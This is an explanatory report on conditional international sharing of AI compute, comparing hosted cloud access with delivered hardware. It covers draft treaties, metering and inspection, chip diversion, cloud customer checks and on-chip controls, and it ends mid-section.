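# Restricting internationally shared compute to approved workloads

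## What it means to share computing power on conditions

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often offer developing states a share of other states' computing power, or "compute", if they accept limits on the AI systems they build. This creates a problem for the supplier because compute is general-purpose. A chip that helps a hospital read X-rays works equally well for training a model that the agreement forbids.

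Suppose such an agreement grants 1,000 H100-equivalents to a regional research centre in a developing state. (The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and analysts use its computing power as a unit for adding up different makes of chip.) The centre's staff want to forecast disease outbreaks, build speech and translation software for languages that few companies support, and model rainfall district by district. In return, the centre promises not to do frontier training, which means training at or near the scale of the most capable models of the day. The supplier then needs a way to check whether the centre keeps its promise, or a way to make the promise hard to break.

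Compute is only one thing rich states could share. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also list cheaper access to finished AI systems and a share of the money AI earns. They see compute and other development resources as the option for states that want to build their own AI, which is also why sharing them raises security concerns. A state given a thousand chips could train a rival model on them, which it could not do with a subsidised subscription to someone else's model.

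### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes the processors in phones and game consoles. Each multiplication or addition a chip performs is a floating-point operation (FLOP). The H100, an AI chip, can perform roughly a million billion (10^15) FLOPs a second at the precision developers commonly use for training.

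A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these weights. The chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, compare the output with the right answer, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, with a new batch each time. No single chip has enough memory for a large model or enough speed to process the data, so developers divide both among many chips, which must combine their corrections in every cycle before any of them can continue. The links between the chips therefore matter nearly as much as the chips do. Developers connect the chips into clusters that work as single systems. Sastry and colleagues observe that a cluster is usually in one place because communication over distance is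 inefficient.

The clusters are so large because a single chip would take far too long to complete a large training run. The leading developers have already passed 10^26 FLOP in a training run. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice, since chips spend much of their time idle, waiting for data or for other chips. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, while 30,000 well-connected H100s would need a little over three months.

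Real clusters have grown well beyond that. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, equates about 450,000 advanced chips with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The research centre's grant comes to less than one per cent of such a machine. According to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends, training compute began to double every six months around 2010, after previously doubling about every two years. A number of FLOP that is at the frontier one year may therefore be ordinary a few years later.

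After training, the model answers users' questions through inference, in which chips run each question through the weights without changing them. Different users' questions do not depend on one another, so a thousand chips can answer them in small separate groups with little traffic between the groups. The World Bank expects that inference could eventually take more compute than training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The research centre might take a model that a company has published and continue its training on recorded conversations from rural clinics, at a tiny fraction of the original run's cost. Much of the centre's legitimate work would probably be fine-tuning, which uses the same cycle of output, comparison and correction as a frontier run. A promise not to train at all would therefore rule out a good part of the work the grant is for, so the promise has to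 limit training by its size or purpose.

### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of the research group's estimates, puts the share that has ended up there since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's share at about 10 per cent, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's study, puts it at 78 per cent of new compute for the first half of 2026. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number, but many of those are weaker models, which is a good reason to measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips.

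Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65 per cent of the world's people but host 3 per cent of the 500 most powerful supercomputers on the public ranking of June 2025, and 1 per cent of their combined capacity, according to the World Bank. Sub-Saharan Africa hosts none of them. The World Bank calls such figures only indicative, because companies guard the details of what they own and countries do not report in a common format.

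Rented compute is distributed in much the same way. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford checked the websites of nine large cloud providers, companies that rent out computers over the internet, and recorded where each offers AI chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 "cloud regions", or groups of linked data centres, with AI chips, in 33 countries. Only 24 of the countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had hardware for inference alone. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. As TIME pointed out, the census leaves out chips that governments hold or technology companies keep for themselves, and it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. A country missing from the census may still have a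 university cluster.

Governments outside the leading group are trying to join it by investing in infrastructure. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from a Washington think tank, shows that governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. But the Middle East and East Asia account for over 80 per cent of the investment it tracks, and the state in the example is unlikely to be in either region. The market is not filling the gap with rented computing power either. In the World Bank's figures for 2023, low-income countries' share of American cloud exports rounds to zero.

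The grant of 1,000 H100-equivalents is tiny compared with current production. Broadcom, which supplies the chips that Google designs for its own use, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it ships 1,000 in a little over an hour. But the recipient would find that much computing power hard to obtain on its own. The World Bank puts the price of one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000, and the buyer also needs a building, a network and a steady supply of electricity.

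### Who holds the machine

The supplier can share its compute with a research centre in two ways. Under hosted access, the chips stay in a facility that the supplier or a trusted operator runs, and the centre's researchers use them over the internet. Under delivered hardware, the supplier ships the chips and the centre runs them itself.

With hosted access, the operator keeps the machine on its own premises and controls the software that allots the chips, connects them and meters their use. The researchers may be administrators of their own virtual machines, free to install what they like, but only the operator's staff can change that underlying software. The operator can also suspend the centre within minutes by changing an account setting, either for a breach of the agreement or for an unrelated reason. Many customers accept these terms. The World Bank lists limited control among the drawbacks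 of renting and low upfront cost among its attractions, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train on.

Delivering the hardware reverses nearly all of this. A thousand H100s would typically arrive as 125 servers with eight chips in each. The centre's own engineers would hold the administrator's password and control the electricity, and they could wipe the disks, replace the operating system and rearrange the cables. The supplier could still withhold spare parts, software updates and the next shipment, and it could send inspectors if the agreement gave it that right. It would also keep any control that the manufacturer had built into the chips, but without one it could not switch them off remotely.

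A data centre can, however, stand in one country and be controlled from another. In the Oxford census, 26 of the regions with AI chips are in the United States, but American companies operate 87, according to The Decoder's account of the same study. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be in other countries. If a foreign company ran such a data centre in the recipient's capital, the arrangement would still be hosted access, because the company would hold the passwords, but the local government could send in the police. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives this as one reason why location matters even for rented machines, because a government with physical jurisdiction can enforce its rules and manage who gets access. Estonia has roughly the reverse arrangement. Since 2017 it has kept backup copies of its state databases on its own servers in a data centre in Luxembourg,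 which grants the site the rights of an embassy.

Who owns the chips matters less than who can log in at the lowest level, who can cut the power, and who can physically remove a server.

### How the arrangement can fail

The centre itself may run forbidden work. For example, its staff, perhaps on their government's orders, might start a training run that the agreement rules out, on chips they are entitled to use. Checks on users' identities and chip locations would not detect this, because every user is who they claim to be and every chip is in its rack.

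An outsider may use the centre's access, with or without the centre's cooperation. A company that cannot get chips of its own might pay for time on the centre's account, place an employee there as a visiting researcher, or steal a password.

The chips may also leave the site. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one large lorry could carry all 125 servers. This can happen only with delivered hardware, since a centre that logs in remotely doesn't have the chips on site.

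"Diversion" covers both the outsider's use of the centre's access and the removal of the chips, and published figures often count only one of them. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling covers chips and servers physically moved into China, but not Chinese customers' remote use of chips in other countries, which American export rules generally allowed at the time. Smuggling figures therefore don't measure how much access people rent or borrow under false pretences. Remedies are also specific to one kind of diversion. Tavenner describes location verification, a family of methods for establishing where a chip physically is, as a way to detect smuggling. These methods would not detect a forbidden job run on a chip in the research centre's server room.

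### What a supplier can ask for

The terms of a grant can restrict who uses the chips, how much computing power they use, or what they run. The supplier needs different information to check each kind of restriction.

A restriction on users might admit only the centre's employees and researchers from partner universities. To check this, the supplier needs users' names and documents, and ownership records for any user that is a company.

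A restriction on quantity might limit the chips in any one job, the chip-hours in a month, or the total FLOP in a single training run, which is the measure draft treaties tend to use to define frontier training. To enforce such a limit, the supplier needs a way to meter use. Sastry and colleagues list ease of measurement among the reasons compute appeals to policymakers, since amounts of it are easy to measure, report and verify, whereas data and algorithms are easily shared. But they were writing about compute in general, and a meter in a room the recipient controls is reliable only if the recipient doesn't tamper with it.

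A restriction on content, such as "health, language and climate work", requires the supplier to learn something about the computation itself, which is harder. At the level of the chip, a rainfall model and a chatbot are both long sequences of multiplications and additions. The centre may also have good reasons to keep its work private, such as protecting patients' records. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing compute can expose personal data and commercial or strategic secrets, and they explore privacy-preserving monitoring among other mechanisms.

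These restrictions depend on one another. A ceiling on quantity does little if one customer can open ten accounts under ten names, so the supplier also needs to check who its users are. A ceiling also lets through small jobs, which can still be harmful. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that need little compute but have dangerous capabilities among the problems that compute governance may fail to catch. In the example, the ban on frontier training mostly restricts quantity, while the list of permitted subjects restricts content, so a supplier might be able to enforce the ban but not the list.

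### The question and the evidence

The main questions are whether a supplier can restrict shared compute to the agreed uses, and above all keep it away from frontier training, and whether the answer differs between hosted access and delivered hardware. No treaty for sharing compute on such conditions is in force yet, so the evidence is indirect and varied. Draft agreements and existing sharing programmes show which conditions people think are worth asking for. Theorists have argued over which form of sharing gives the supplier more control and what the recipient gives up. Researchers have tried in the laboratory to tell training from other work by signals such as a chip's power draw, and engineers have developed prototype chips with built-in limits. Cloud providers have years of practice in checking their customers. Prosecutors and trade statisticians have traced diverted chips. Since the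 1980s, governments have occasionally sold powerful computers to states they did not fully trust, on condition of supervision.

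## What draft agreements and sharing programmes ask of recipients

The main draft agreements come from researchers, not governments. They specify precisely how much training a state may do but are vague about what it gets in return. Existing programmes for allocating compute do specify each user's share, to the hour, but their designers focused on good science and gave little thought to frontier training.

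### The 2025 superintelligence draft

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives its articles in full with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because Scher and colleagues expect such AI would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body answering to both would do the daily work.

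The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Linked sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

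The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that leading developers have already passed. Scher and colleagues set this threshold slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute. They also want a margin for better methods, because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year, according to one estimate they cite.

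The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden set of 16 chips would be of little use for a forbidden run. The research centre's 1,000 H100-equivalents are over sixty times the limit. At the same speed per chip, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three hours, so any training job that used the whole machine for that long would need approval.

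To get approval for a training run, the centre would first have to submit all its training code, all its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present, and either side could refuse. The centre could use only training methods on an approved list, and it would have to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. If the centre were fine-tuning a speech model on recordings from rural clinics, foreign officials would have a right to supervised access to those recordings. Scher and colleagues include some safeguards. Reviewers can look at data on site, the facility logs their access, and inspectors may not carry away storage devices. The technical body may also exempt medical technology or presume approval for it. A health ministry might still find these terms hard to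 accept.

Article VII would let monitors check what the chips are doing by methods that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip controls such as a remote off switch, and operator declarations, which the technical body could test by rerunning the declared jobs. Experiments would have to show whether such measurements can separate training from inference. If they cannot, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and someone to keep verifying that they stay off. The recipient would then lose the use of its machine even if it had done nothing wrong.

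In their commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so until the technology matures, chips would have to be either monitored by inspectors on site or kept switched off. They expect secure controls on the chips to take another two to five years, based on an earlier estimate. In the meantime, some owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet. They do not consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. But a state that had insisted on delivered hardware would then own chips it could use only remotely, which is close to the hosted access it had turned down.

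Scher and colleagues think hidden data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents are probably easy to find. They consider it unclear whether those with 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. If the research centre's servers were all moved out of their building together, the group would be about the size at which detection becomes uncertain.

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, but the article does not stop those states from renting chips inside member states. According to the commentary, this is acceptable because monitors would already be watching those chips. Members could also ban rentals, or even access to finished models, if necessary. Article I seems to conflict with allowing rentals, because it reserves for members any AI activity that is acceptable only under international supervision.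 A member that rented a cluster to a non-member for a 10^23 FLOP run would comply with Article VI but arguably breach Article I.

### What a recipient would get

Scher and colleagues mention "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as one way to encourage states to join, but their articles on training and chips do not oblige anyone to provide it. The coalition would normally approve sales of chips to a member, which could also keep using the chips it owned, under supervision. This permission has some value to a state with money to spend on data centres, but very little to one that cannot afford the chips.

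The Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is also an agreement about who may buy chips. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would set safeguards for frontier training, and members would export large quantities of the newest chips only to states that met them. Recipients would keep the chips in their own data centres. Belfield also wants the agency to promote access to AI, but the agreement itself only controls chip imports.

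Belfield wants to leave small-scale compute mostly alone, and he thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Under his proposal, a grant of 1,000 H100-equivalents to the research centre would probably attract little attention. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would visit the centre.

A shorter draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), covers benefit sharing in one sentence, which does not mention compute. In it, states promise to work together in good faith on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world.

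*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers recipients more. It would require the states that gain most from frontier AI to pay for programmes that benefit the others, especially members in the global South, partly as compensation for the burden of regulation. Recipients would choose from a menu that could include cheaper use of finished models, help with adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, training for local staff, and cash. Of these, inference capacity is closest to the research centre's grant. It would let the centre run a translation system for the public, but if the supplier could restrict the capacity to inference, the centre could not use it to fine-tune the system. O'Keefe cautions that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, such as compute or model weights.

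Dennis and colleagues, in the Centre for the Governance of AI's full report on benefit sharing, are the most open to sharing compute itself, in either form. States could build a common pool, much as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and admit users by agreed criteria, such as where they are and whether their work would benefit poorer countries. Alternatively, governments, charities or companies could subsidise chips or cloud time. The report distinguishes two kinds of cloud service. One gives the customer direct use of virtual machines, which suits skilled teams that want to build unusual models, and the other supplies ready-made tools for building applications. Because the supplier decides what the ready-made tools can do, a supplier worried about forbidden training would have good reason to prefer them, while the research centre's engineers might well want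 the virtual machines.

Some proposals are too general to address these choices. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Transferring technology could mean providing servers or remote access to someone else's, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities would require quite different precautions in each case. The Oxford institute behind the framework addressed compute more directly in a September 2026 paper on cooperation through the G20 group of large economies.

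### Why the same number can mean different limits

Miotti's proposal and the one by Scher and colleagues both set their main threshold at 10^24 FLOP, but a recipient would face different prohibitions under each.

One difference is how they count operations. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because chips handle those faster. Read literally, his definition would count nothing in a run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, however large the run. Negotiators could easily fix this by following Scher and colleagues, who count either all the operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

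The drafts also differ in what they ban. Miotti's treaty would prohibit possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing one. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had released the weights. The research centre could not use any of these models under Miotti's treaty. The later draft would let it run them freely and fine-tune them with up to 10^23 FLOP, subject to approval above 10^22 FLOP. This difference matters more than the shared 10^24 threshold for a centre that works mainly by adapting published models.

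The limits would also change over time, rising in one draft and possibly falling in the other two. Belfield starts from the 10^26 FLOP threshold that governments had begun to use for extra scrutiny, and he expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. The other two drafts allow for lower limits as training methods improve. In the one by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days before it needed approval from the coalition's executive council. The centre could therefore plan a legal run and find it forbidden a month later. If the limit kept falling, the centre could do less with the same chips each year, which would weaken a benefit meant to make membership attractive.

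### What happens after a breach

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment of anyone they credibly believe to be building superintelligence. The draft treats unauthorised training that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. These measures seem hard to apply proportionately to a case such as a university whose visiting student ran a job ten times too large.

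The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, including on whether to inspect suspected sites. A recipient state would therefore have no vote on its own case, and either member could block action against a friendly state.

Miotti leaves most enforcement for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith over independent inspection and an international agency. They would also report suspected builders of highly dangerous systems to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member could again protect an ally.

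Belfield relies on members' ability to stop selling new chips, which a state that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying because chips become outdated quickly. He would also set up a chip registry, hold owners responsible for where their chips are, conduct random audits, and later require security features in the hardware. Cutting off supplies works best against a state with long-term ambitions at the frontier. It would do little to stop a recipient that wanted one forbidden run and already had enough chips for it, and with a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, old chips would be enough.

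In O'Keefe's framework, international experts and other member states would evaluate each state's compliance, and powerful members would add their own intelligence and diplomatic pressure. States that persistently broke the agreement could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether states could monitor and enforce such an agreement at an acceptable cost.

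Dennis and colleagues discuss safeguards for sharing programmes rather than drafting a treaty. Recipients could accept audits and reporting duties, and cloud providers could infer what kind of job a customer is running (workload classification) to check that shared compute is not training high-risk models. They acknowledge that outside monitoring limits poorer countries' freedom to direct their own AI development, which is one of the main reasons to share compute. They also note that a state that came to depend on shared AI could face threats to withdraw it over unrelated policies. None of the other proposals has a rule against such threats.

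Even a well-worded agreement cannot ensure that states will comply. Scher and colleagues, who borrow heavily from the NPT, note that the treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without signing it. North Korea signed the treaty, left it and also acquired the bomb. States do not reliably keep promises to give, either. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded the target in 2023. Given this record, it would be sensible for a recipient to want its compute before it gives anything up, and for a supplier to want inspectors in place before it provides the compute.

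### Programmes that already share compute

Several governments already give researchers computing time, mostly within their own countries. The American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves academic researchers, and the European Union has invested in shared supercomputers through EuroHPC. Dennis and colleagues observe that such programmes are overwhelmingly in high-income countries and may widen the gap with other countries. India is an exception. According to *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Digital Watch's account of a panel discussion, India's national IndiaAI programme aims to provide 38,000 AI chips, and there is a proposal for a platform called Maitri to share access to computing resources.

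These are all forms of hosted access. NAIRR and EuroHPC award computing time much as science funders award grants. Applicants describe their project and estimate how much time it needs, and reviewers judge whether the work is worthwhile and suits the machine. Successful applicants get a fixed allowance for a fixed period, must use it for the approved project, and report on the results. IndiaAI is closer to a subsidised market, in which private companies supply the chips and the government pays part of the hourly price.

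The terms include restrictions on what recipients may use the compute for. EuroHPC, for instance, has reserved its machines for civilian work. Reviewers apply such a rule mainly by reading the proposal, and they can check again when they read the final report, but the user writes both documents. Suppose a team is awarded 50,000 chip-hours for a rainfall model and uses them to train a chatbot. The accounting system would show only that the team had used its hours. Someone might notice when the promised rainfall paper failed to appear, but by then the chatbot would be finished and its weights copied elsewhere.

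A domestic funder can accept this because the likely loss is some wasted public money, and a researcher caught cheating risks losing future grants and a job. A supplier dealing with an institute in another state has much less leverage over the people involved, particularly if they are acting on their government's orders.

The allowance of hours is a stronger control because the operator's own system counts the hours and can stop the job when they run out, whatever the user wrote in the application. A chip can perform only so many operations in an hour, so the allowance also caps the FLOP a project can use. The operator can enforce it without inspecting the work.

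## Arguments for hosted access and for delivered hardware

The theoretical case for hosting rests on the operator's ability to meter use, which also lets a public funder enforce an allowance of hours without reading anyone's code. A supplier that ships the chips gives up that ability.

### What a host can do

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) makes the case for hosting to the US Department of Commerce, which was considering how its export controls should treat rented chips. It compares exported chips with rented ones on four points: which country gets the computing power, who uses it, what they use it for, and whether the supplier can change the terms later. An exporter controls the first destination and the first buyer, but very little after that. A cloud provider can keep checking all four, because it has to measure customers' time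 on its machines to bill them.

The provider could learn more from the research centre's order than from its bill, which would not show whether the hours went into one training run or fifty small jobs. A large training run needs many chips with fast links between them, which a customer has to ask for. Heim and Egan note that in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. They suggest alarms at 50 and 80 per cent of a compute threshold, so that the provider can look into a customer before it reaches the threshold.

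The host can also stop the work by suspending the customer's cloud account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, rates this as usable today and enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that a provider renting out compute can renegotiate terms at every renewal, while a seller must usually wait three or four years for the buyer to replace its chips.

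After a suspension, the host still has the chips and can give them to another user the next morning. It can't take back a model that the centre has already copied elsewhere, so the value of a cut-off depends on how quickly the host notices a breach. A run of 10^24 FLOP would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about a month at a realistic speed. A host that checked usage records weekly would have several chances to stop that run, but it would see a fine-tuning job that takes an afternoon only after the job had finished.

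### What the host's powers depend on

All of this assumes an honest host. A commercial provider earns more when its customers use more hours, and it has little reason to ask questions that the law does not require. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. Under a treaty, the other members would see only what the host chose to report. If an American company hosted the research centre, for example, China would have to take the company's usage logs on trust. Hosted access would therefore need some outside check on the host, much as delivered hardware needs one on the recipient.

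The host also has to see enough of a customer's workload to tell whether it is approved. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means. Heim and Egan concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and would have providers rely on chip-hours, cluster type and how the chips are networked. Those signals suit a ban on large training runs, but providers would learn almost nothing from them about whether a small model was meant for diagnosing malaria or for writing malware.

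The host's government must also be willing to act. For years the United States left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips they could not buy. Tan suggests that it held back because rentals earned money for American firms and might give American intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI development, and because Washington could carry out the threat of a ban only once. China might also have retaliated, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after the United States widened its export controls. When Tan wrote in May 2026, American officials could set conditions on remote use when they licensed chip exports, but had chosen not to. If the research centre broke its terms, the host's government might similarly weigh the breach against a trade deal or a military base.

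RAND expects leverage at every renewal, while Tan describes leverage that works only once. Both could be right, but about different customers. A cut-off would send Chinese companies to China's own chipmakers, and the threat would be much weaker after that. The research centre has no such alternative, so a host could threaten it repeatedly.

### Access without a shipment

An exported chip has a serial number, a customs declaration and a delivery address, while remote use of a chip is recorded mainly on the host's own systems. American export controls did not clearly cover renting chips remotely, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill before the US Congress. According to Tan, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre without breaking American law. The Institute for Security and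 Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers whom the chip controls shut out. It observes that to close that path, officials would have to manage the use of chips over time, which is more work than blocking a shipment.

Customers can also hide who really uses an account, for instance behind a shell company with respectable papers, and they could split a large job among several providers so that each sees only a small one. Heim and Egan propose that providers ask who ultimately owns each customer and who its key staff are. To catch split jobs, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. This would work only if the customer used the same name with both providers.

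A recipient could help a forbidden run without breaking any rule on the shared machine. Heim and Egan warn that a state could send its small, harmless jobs to rented chips, freeing its own chips for a large training run. They raise this as a risk of cloud access, but it applies just as much to delivered hardware. The effect would be slight if the state had hardly any chips of its own. If it had a large national cluster, the supplier would need to know about all the state's chips, not only the ones it had provided.

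### Who sees the data

A host that can inspect the research centre's work can also read its patients' records, and the host's government may be able to read them too. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and he counts this among the possible benefits of letting Chinese companies stay on American clouds. A health ministry would have reason to refuse an offer of hosted access because of the same surveillance.

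The centre could ask for confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's work so that even the operator cannot read it, but then the operator cannot check the work either. Heim and Egan mostly avoid this conflict by relying on billing records, but it arises again if the agreement restricts the content of the work. A supplier that insists on "health, language and climate work" has to look at the data, trust the centre's description, or find an auditor whom both sides would allow to see the data.

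### The fear of being cut off

The leverage that RAND recommends to Washington is a risk to recipients. If the centre's translation service ran in every rural clinic, the host would lose some revenue by suspending it, but nurses would be unable to talk to their patients. Dennis and colleagues describe how the pressure could start before a state joins, if a leading state put new controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade and then offered to relax them as a "benefit".

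One answer is a contract. In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Li and Mueller (2026) recommend that before states rely on shared data centres, they settle whose law applies, who may enter the building, who audits the operator, and how a customer can leave. They also ask what happens if a government invokes emergency powers, which is when a service guarantee is most likely to fail. A stronger guarantee also leaves the supplier with less control, and a contract that forbade all suspensions would defeat the purpose of hosting. A compromise might let the host suspend an account for a few days on evidence of a breach. The host would then have to restore service unless an independent panel upheld the suspension. The panel would need access to the evidence, which again raises the question of who sees the data.

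Another answer is to give the off switch to an international body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to advanced systems. It mentions as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan from which eligible states can buy if their normal supply fails. The comparison is less reassuring for compute because computing power, unlike uranium, can't be stored. If the fuel bank closed, a reactor that had already loaded its fuel would run for another year or so, but a data centre that loses its electricity has no stored computing power to supply to its customers.

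States could also pool their money in a regional centre under a neutral operator. At a United Nations forum in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed an alliance modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. He said Gavi has separate groups to handle the money, decide what to buy and decide how to share it out, and that it now buys more than a third of the world's vaccines each year. A Canadian official on the panel added that countries bargain better together. Steibel said Brazil, which has 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power by his figures, needed access, and he did not call for a data centre in every country.

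A regional operator would make it harder for a distant supplier to single out one customer. But the host state's police could still enter the building, and a landlocked country might fear its neighbour more than the United States. The chips would also probably come from an American company, under export terms set by the US government. Li and Mueller themselves warn that shared infrastructure can create new forms of lock-in.

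Ownership offers some further protection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners who had to move their chips into monitored facilities would keep legal title to them. A recipient that likewise owned its servers in a neutral data centre could not lose them to a higher bidder, although the host could still switch them off.

### Local control and a site to inspect

If the research centre kept the chips in its own building, it could keep its patients' recordings in the country and continue working if an undersea cable broke or a foreign government cut off access. At the United Nations forum, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI argued that people could benefit sooner through popular apps such as WhatsApp. Other panellists, according to Digital Watch, saw local machines as necessary for local invention and technological sovereignty.

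This independence wears out with the hardware. Still, a supplier that refuses to send new chips gives the clinics years of warning.

Delivered hardware also gives inspectors a definite place to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes continuous monitoring and inspections to confirm the number and type of chips at a site, with sites too weak for a large training run exempt from closer checks. An inspector visiting a building of hosted chips might find a hundred thousand of them, which software assigns to different customers from hour to hour. In the centre's server room, the inspector would expect 125 servers and could count them in a morning. The count would not show what the chips had been doing. It also would not rule out a joint run, because methods of distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, are improving and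 could make several small sites useful together.

The recipient must also accept whatever monitoring the others consider adequate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that a strong enough suspicion of tampering can undermine an agreement even if nobody has tampered. The recipient might then have to disclose every workload or, as under the draft by Scher and colleagues, switch the chips off. A recipient that had insisted on its own hardware for privacy and continuity would lose one or the other.

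### Checks inside the chips

In their comparison, Heim and Egan write that exporters have no control over how a buyer uses a chip "at this stage", and they add in a footnote that mechanisms in the hardware might one day change this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such design, which puts a small security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to verify or restrict what the chip does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie work out what this design would mean for chips in a country the supplier does not trust.

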